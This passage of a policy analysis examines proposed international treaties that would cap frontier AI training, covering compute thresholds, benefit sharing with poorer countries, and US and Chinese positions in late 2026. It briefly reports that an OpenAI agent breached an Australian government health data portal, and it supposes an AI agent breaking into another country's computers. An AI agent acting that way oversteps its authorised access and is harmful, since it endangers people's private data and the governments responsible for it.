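In return, other countries would get some protection from the danger and could keep buying AI chips. Only parties could own chips that need supervision, and sales between parties would normally be approved. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure as further inducements, and using economic sanctions if needed. The chip rule resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban more than its fund, because a country that joins mostly keeps the right to buy chips it could have bought without the treaty.

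### Audits, trade certificates and CBDR

A less drastic treaty would allow large training runs under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers must pass audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

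This treaty would mainly bind companies that train very large models. But when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the institutes they listed were in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so rich governments would have been the first to hold the power to pause. They leave global inequality outside their paper's scope. Poorer countries would also have to rely on tests that are still unreliable. Small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

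Trager and colleagues rely more on trade in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organization that certifies countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs inspector can't see whether AI helped to design a shirt or schedule its delivery. The Montreal Protocol's idea of restricting circuit boards cleaned with CFCs had the same weakness. The ban could also hurt countries that train no large models, because a government without trained regulators might fail certification and its exporters might lose sales. Poorer countries would probably need help to qualify.

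The G77's statements on AI avoided common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), but the principle appears in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the project. They propose that each country's duties depend on its level of development, technical capacity and existing ability to govern AI. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and those affected would have rights of supervision.

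This version of CBDR relies on capability and largely leaves out past harm, which would be hard to measure for AI. It leaves China's obligations unclear because it doesn't rank technical capacity against level of development. Duties based on technical capacity would fall heavily on Chinese companies, while duties based on development might not. The UN climate convention left a similar choice open in 1992, and countries argued about it for decades.

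For poorer countries, the World Internet Conference report proposes development funds through the World Bank and regional banks, bonds, and private investment in computing centres. Countries that met agreed targets for building AI capacity could have some of their debt cancelled. The report's main controls on dangerous AI are monitoring, joint testing and emergency powers to suspend research, rather than a fixed limit on computing.

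### How many countries a threshold reaches

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a compute threshold could apply to every country and still constrain very few, provided it were high.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. Scaling up from that estimate gives these rough times:

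| Chips | Cost of the chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The costs leave out buildings and electricity, and large clusters lose some speed because their chips must exchange data. Even so, the level of the threshold greatly affects who would be constrained. A limit of 10^26, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report, would constrain only owners of tens of thousands of chips. A limit of 10^24 would also constrain medium-sized companies in Brazil or India, which could buy a thousand chips and reach that level in under two weeks.

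Researchers generally propose lower compute limits for treaties than governments have set in their own rules. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for limits of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The two lowest would restrict work in many countries that are not frontier AI states.

The limit might also have to fall over time. Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could match what 10^24 operations achieve today with:

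10^24 ÷ 3^5 = about 4 × 10^21 operations

Sixteen chips could do that in three days. The 2025 draft restricts research partly to prevent this. From the day Kenya joined, the restriction would apply to a university in Nairobi as much as to a company in California. A treaty with a high compute threshold and no limits on research would impose much lighter obligations on Kenya, but it would also be easier to get around.

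### Why data-centre hosts matter

The 10 per cent of computing power outside the United States and China could still be dangerous. If the 500 largest systems together had the power of a million H100s, that share would equal 100,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days if they all worked together. In reality, this computing power is spread over many countries and owners, but a large new data centre could hold that many chips.

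An American company that could not do a large training run at home might rent a data centre in a country outside the treaty, perhaps through a local subsidiary. A treaty could reduce this by binding companies wherever they operate, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter. Saudi Arabia, which plans 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, would therefore matter much more to a treaty than one would expect from its record of training models.

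Hosts could also become important quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-member country that buys enough chips to train a model at the legal limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt centre would take 12. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so they could stay ahead of such a country. This would protect the members, but a single outsider could then lead them to withdraw and end the limit for everyone.

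Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Under a deal between the two countries without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. On AI governance more generally, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that most states are not directly involved. It suggests that perhaps the strongest argument for including them is that rules must be global to be effective, partly because bad actors can move or hide their location.

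Denying chips to countries outside the treaty would weaken new hosts but leave them the chips they already had. It would also require Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly sign as a separate state if China led the treaty. The 2025 draft suggests that Taiwan accept the rules through a side arrangement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

### A grace period and a ceiling

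The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a grace period in which they could use more CFCs before every country had to give them up. A compute threshold includes no such period for latecomers. A country with no large models can train bigger ones until it reaches the limit, but cannot go past it. Countries already above the limit keep the models they trained before it applied, much as the nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that amount, so a newcomer could not normally train a model on the same scale while the 2025 draft's ban lasted.

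Poorer countries could reasonably object that such a rule freezes the present inequality. The leaders would also keep their data centres, their experienced engineers and the income from their existing models. At the Geneva dialogue, Zambia and China both claimed an equal right to develop AI. A ceiling below the level the leaders have already reached is hard to reconcile with that right, especially if it lasts for decades.

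However, the leaders would probably move further ahead without a limit. If the limit stopped their progress too, newcomers could catch up in new training, at least up to the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead. Anyone can already download many of the larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, and the draft would not recall them. The objection is therefore weaker for Lesotho, which mainly wants to use AI, than for India, which might otherwise train frontier models itself.

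The objection also depends on whether countries are entitled to build AI or only to benefit from it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They distinguish this from a right to help govern the technology. On their view, Lesotho might be entitled under a treaty to better medicine through AI, but not to train a frontier model.

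One of their arguments rests on human rights. They acknowledge that it is strongest when people depend on a technology for basic needs such as food, health and education, and that it weakens once those needs are met. They doubt that most current uses of AI are necessary for meeting such needs. The argument therefore supports providing useful services to poor countries better than it supports equality in frontier AI. Another of their arguments, that inventors draw on knowledge that all of humanity built up, could justify wider sharing.

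### When the limit could rise

A temporary limit would be easier for latecomers to accept. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. For AI, he recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

Each way of deciding when to end the limit has drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies might spend the last year stockpiling chips for the day the limit ends. A council of experts could consider progress in safety, but a government that disagreed with the council might break the treaty or leave it. Before the limit ends, Scher and colleagues would want several years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

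These tests measure safety, not whether poorer countries are ready to use a higher limit. If the limit rose tenfold after ten years, an American company with idle data centres could start a larger training run within days, while a country without data centres might need years to build them. A review date would therefore do little to reduce the inequality unless poorer countries had gained computing power and expertise by then.

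Finke assumes that the first members would be the NATO countries and China, though he expects them to press others to join. India, Brazil and all of Africa would therefore be missing when the new organization began its work.

### Who sets the limit

Some proposals would let an international laboratory train models with more computation than any single country could use. Scholefield and colleagues describe one in which only a joint laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 operations, and no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. If every member could use the laboratory's models, a country could benefit from more capable AI than it was allowed to build. But the laboratory would need a host and many chips, so its members would have to trust the host not to keep the best results for itself.

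The proposals also differ in how much say they give to countries without frontier AI. The 2025 draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that they can change the rules quickly. A 2023 proposal by Miotti and Wasil would have all parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The World Internet Conference report proposes hearings on how governance bodies reach their decisions. It cites a UN count in which seven countries had taken part in all of seven recent AI governance initiatives, while 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none.

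A stronger version would follow the Montreal Protocol, which uses separate majorities for developing countries and all other parties. An AI treaty could require a majority of frontier AI states and a majority of the rest, so that neither group could raise the ceiling alone.

Such a rule could also delay an urgent tightening of a threshold if a new method made small training runs dangerous. The 2025 draft's emergency power might address this by letting the treaty's director-general change a threshold immediately for 30 days. The parties could hold their slower vote during that time.

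### Comparing the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, describes three broad ways to share AI's benefits. Countries could receive resources for building AI (such as computing power), access to finished AI systems, or part of the income from AI. A treaty could also offer joint research. If a treaty seeks universal participation, it matters whether countries can get a benefit without joining and whether the benefit helps someone build or misuse a dangerous system.

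| Benefit | Cost to the supplier | Can the members keep it from outsiders? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used over the internet | Moderate, and rises with use | Mostly, though people can resell access | Somewhat; the supplier can watch for misuse |
| Open models to download | Low, apart from lost sales | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous, and nobody can recall it |
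| Computing used remotely | High | Yes | Somewhat; the operator can check what runs |
| Chips delivered to the country | High | Yes, but buyers may resell them | Yes, without inspections |
| Money | The full amount | Yes | Only through what it buys |
| Joint research on safety or medicine | Fairly low | Only until the results are published | Usually little |
| Joint research on more capable AI | High | Partly | Yes |

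Open models are the easiest benefit to deliver to everyone, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include them among several methods that transformative AI will probably need. But open models give no country a reason to join a treaty, because governments can download them without joining. Online access to a supplier's model is a better incentive, since the supplier can close a non-member's accounts. However, it could also close a member's accounts during an unrelated dispute, so some governments might prefer an older open model that nobody can switch off.

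Many developing countries say they lack computing power. According to the World Internet Conference report, Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income, key equipment such as AI chips often costs 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed ones. Supplying computing power would therefore be valuable, but it would also give the recipients some of the capacity the treaty is meant to control.

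Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A 0.1 per cent charge on that spending would raise about $725 million a year. Two years of the charge would cover the lower end of the $1 billion to $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General wanted for his Global Fund for AI.

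If the charge were divided equally among the 92 least developed, landlocked or small island states, each would receive about $7.9 million a year. That would buy about 250 H100s at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. Those chips could run existing models for hospitals and schools. They could also complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 47 days, but any further training would put the country in breach.

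Delivering the chips would create 92 more places to inspect. The same money could instead pay for time in a few monitored data centres, perhaps one in each region, which officials and researchers could use over the internet. This would be safer and probably cheaper to run, because a shared centre wastes less capacity. But most recipients would depend on equipment in another country, and the countries hosting the centres would gain jobs, skills and some influence over the treaty.

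## What the United States and China accept and offer, late 2026

A treaty that capped frontier training would mostly restrict the United States and China, and other members would probably expect them to pay for many of the benefits. By late November 2026 both governments had called for some safeguards on AI, but neither had proposed capping its own frontier models or funding countries that accept a cap.

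### Voluntary rules in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It also doesn't specify what officials should use the 30 days for, beyond establishing that a model is covered.

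This access comes after training, when a developer has already used the computing power that a treaty would limit. To comply with a cap, the US government would have to know about a large training run before it started and be able to forbid it. A later order could quickly reverse this order, but a lasting permit system would probably need an act of Congress.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The audits could still help a treaty, since inspectors would want many of the same records.

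In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He sounded more open after meeting President Xi Jinping in November. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

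A training cap could easily fail that test, because a strict cap would leave some of American companies' new data centres underused. Rules on testing models or reporting incidents would cost far less.

### The American record on UN bodies and funds

The United States attends UN meetings on AI but rejects UN authority over it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI.

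US payments to international funds have depended heavily on who was president. In 2014 the United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, but it had paid only $2 billion by 2023. Trump's second administration cancelled the rest, along with a later pledge, and then left the fund. By contrast, presidents of both parties paid into the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund for decades, perhaps partly because American chemical companies sold the substitutes the treaty required.

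Governments such as Brazil's or Kenya's would therefore have good reason to doubt an American promise to make yearly payments for as long as a treaty lasts. Money paid in advance, or computing equipment already in the country, would be more convincing.

### What China has said about its own models

China supports the UN much more than the United States does. It hosted an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the UN the "central role" in global governance. The statement backs the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and calls on governments to carry out the capacity-building resolution that China sponsored in 2024.

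On frontier models, the statement says that leading companies should pursue research "with prudence", add guardrails and deploy their models safely, and that AI should always remain under human control. It doesn't set a maximum model size, name an inspector or specify a penalty, so a Chinese company could follow it fully and still train a model ten times larger than its last one.

The statement also calls for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". China could accept a single compute threshold because the same rule would apply to every country, or reject one for denying others the same opportunity if American companies had already passed it. It could also ask for lighter duties, since it still calls itself a developing country.

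China has more practice than the United States at controlling AI companies. Since 2023 it has required many generative AI services to pass a security assessment before they open to the public. These assessments mostly concern content and apply to services offered to the public, so they don't limit training. But they suggest the Chinese government could enforce a cap at home if it wanted one.

Xi also opposes using national security to restrict AI technology. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he objected in Shanghai to stretching the concept of national security and to putting one country's security above that of others. American chip controls were the obvious target. A treaty that denied chips to non-members would also rely on such controls, although China might object less if it helped decide who got the chips.

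### The dialogue announced in September

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a meeting would take place by November.

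ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements the two governments published about their dialogue on AI. In both, the two countries agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The statements are almost the same apart from the dialogue's name. China's calls it the AI Dialogue, while the American one calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

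Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides set the next formal session for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the session went ahead.

The agenda is modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected arrangements for reporting incidents but no comprehensive AI governance. Under such arrangements, if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, for example, the first government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack.

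Even a channel for sharing AI incidents would require new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A treaty with a compute threshold would also need reports of large training runs, so an incident channel could be a useful first step. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

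### No seat for other countries

The September announcements give other countries no role. The only hint of one comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It suggests that the talks should cover how to grade AI risks and report incidents, and that more countries should be heard. It doesn't invite other countries to take part, and the account doesn't speak officially for the Chinese government.

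Other countries already have a direct interest. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would not require either government to warn Australia of a similar incident.

Two-country talks can still lead to a wider agreement. In 2014 the United States and China announced their climate targets together, and nearly every country accepted the Paris Agreement a year later. But those targets had numbers and dates, and a UN negotiation was already under way. The AI dialogue so far has no such targets and no UN negotiation alongside it.

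### Human control of military AI

The clearest limit to come out of Shenzhen was on military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. This is the American account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

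In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems broader, but nobody has defined a "major" action or proposed a way to check compliance. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and competition in AI. The agreement limits how armed forces use AI, so it wouldn't stop either country from training a larger model.

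Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Two American partnerships and a Chinese organization

Both governments already offer other countries some benefits without asking them to accept limits on AI:

| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Partnership | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
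|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | United States | China |
| Began | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 24 | 35 | 29 |
| Main purpose | Secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals | A pro-growth approach to AI | AI development and governance, especially in the Global South |
| What a country signs | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement | Founding agreement |
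| Money or aid | Three grants of $1 million to $50 million | None reported | No sum given; China separately offers 5,000 training places |
| Limit on frontier training | None | None | None |

The signatories to Pax Silica include countries that matter to the chip industry, such as Japan and the Netherlands, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Its grants will pay for a digital system that identifies trusted shipments and speeds chips, AI equipment and minerals through customs. The first trial is in Panama, and other Pax Silica countries could join later. The three grants total at most $150 million, and the system also serves American companies.

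WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is open to all countries, and the founding members listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. Ten of the listed members are in Africa. The list does not include India, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia.

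China supports the UN forums, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. WAICO could therefore become a rival to those forums. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so he evidently didn't object. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

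Xi's 5,000 training places for developing countries are spread over five years, or 1,000 a year. The G77 has more than 130 members, so each would get about seven or eight places a year if they were divided equally. Even if each place cost $20,000, the programme would cost $20 million a year, far less than Guterres wants for his Global Fund for AI.

### Computing power is harder to get

Neither offer helps developing countries that want large amounts of computing power much. American policy became more restrictive in November, when a Commerce Department rule increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A data centre in Southeast Asia that rents computing power to Chinese customers could lose business under such a rule.

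Trump went further on 20 November and said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became policy, it would rule out one of the safer ways to share benefits, in which American companies run monitored data centres in several regions for poorer countries to use. It would also make Pax Silica less attractive to countries that hope to host data centres. But he said this at a press conference, and the administration may not act on it.

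Access to American models can also be cut off. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing with Tanner, argued in July that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had hurt the government's prospects for exporting AI. Governments that had planned to rely on those models might now value an open one more, even if it is less capable.

### Do these offers weaken the case for joining a treaty?

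A treaty's benefits attract a country only to the extent that the country can't get them elsewhere. In the earlier example, a payment of 5 was enough for a country to join once the treaty had 30 members. If a country can already get 3 of those 5 from Pax Silica or WAICO, the treaty adds only 2, and the country waits to join until the treaty has 60 members.

Competition between the United States and China could also let other countries demand more in return for joining, because a country that both want as a partner can ask each for a better offer. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so neither group seems to insist on exclusive membership.

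At present, the effect is probably small. A few places on training courses or faster customs would not replace what India or Brazil might want in return for agreeing not to train frontier models. Chips would matter more, because the proposed treaties rely heavily on denying them to countries that don't join. Huawei showed a new system for training large models at the Shanghai conference, so China might one day supply chips to countries that the United States refuses to supply. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", although he has an interest in saying so.

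If the United States and China led a treaty together, its members could deny American and Chinese chips to countries outside it. The two governments could also reserve the best terms in their existing partnerships for countries that accepted the treaty's limits. These partnerships therefore draw countries away from a treaty mainly while the two governments are rivals.

### Do they show that benefits attract members?

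WAICO gained 29 founding members at a single ceremony, and 35 countries signed the joint statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership at the Pax Silica summit in June. Countries may be willing to sign up if the benefits are good enough, but these two cases don't prove it.

But these countries gave up very little by signing, so even a tiny benefit could have been enough to persuade them. Politics could also explain many of the signatures. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela have reasons to support a Chinese organization whatever it offers, and Argentina's president is close to Trump. Xi also offered the training places to developing countries generally, not just WAICO's members, so a country could hope for a place without joining.

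The clearest example of anyone accepting a real restriction in return for AI technology is G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 and 2024 it dropped Chinese suppliers and sold Chinese investments to protect its access to American technology, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 evidently valued access to advanced chips and models enough to make a considerable sacrifice, but it did so in order to build more AI. A training cap would limit what countries such as the Emirates can build, and G42's choice doesn't show what they would want in return for accepting one.
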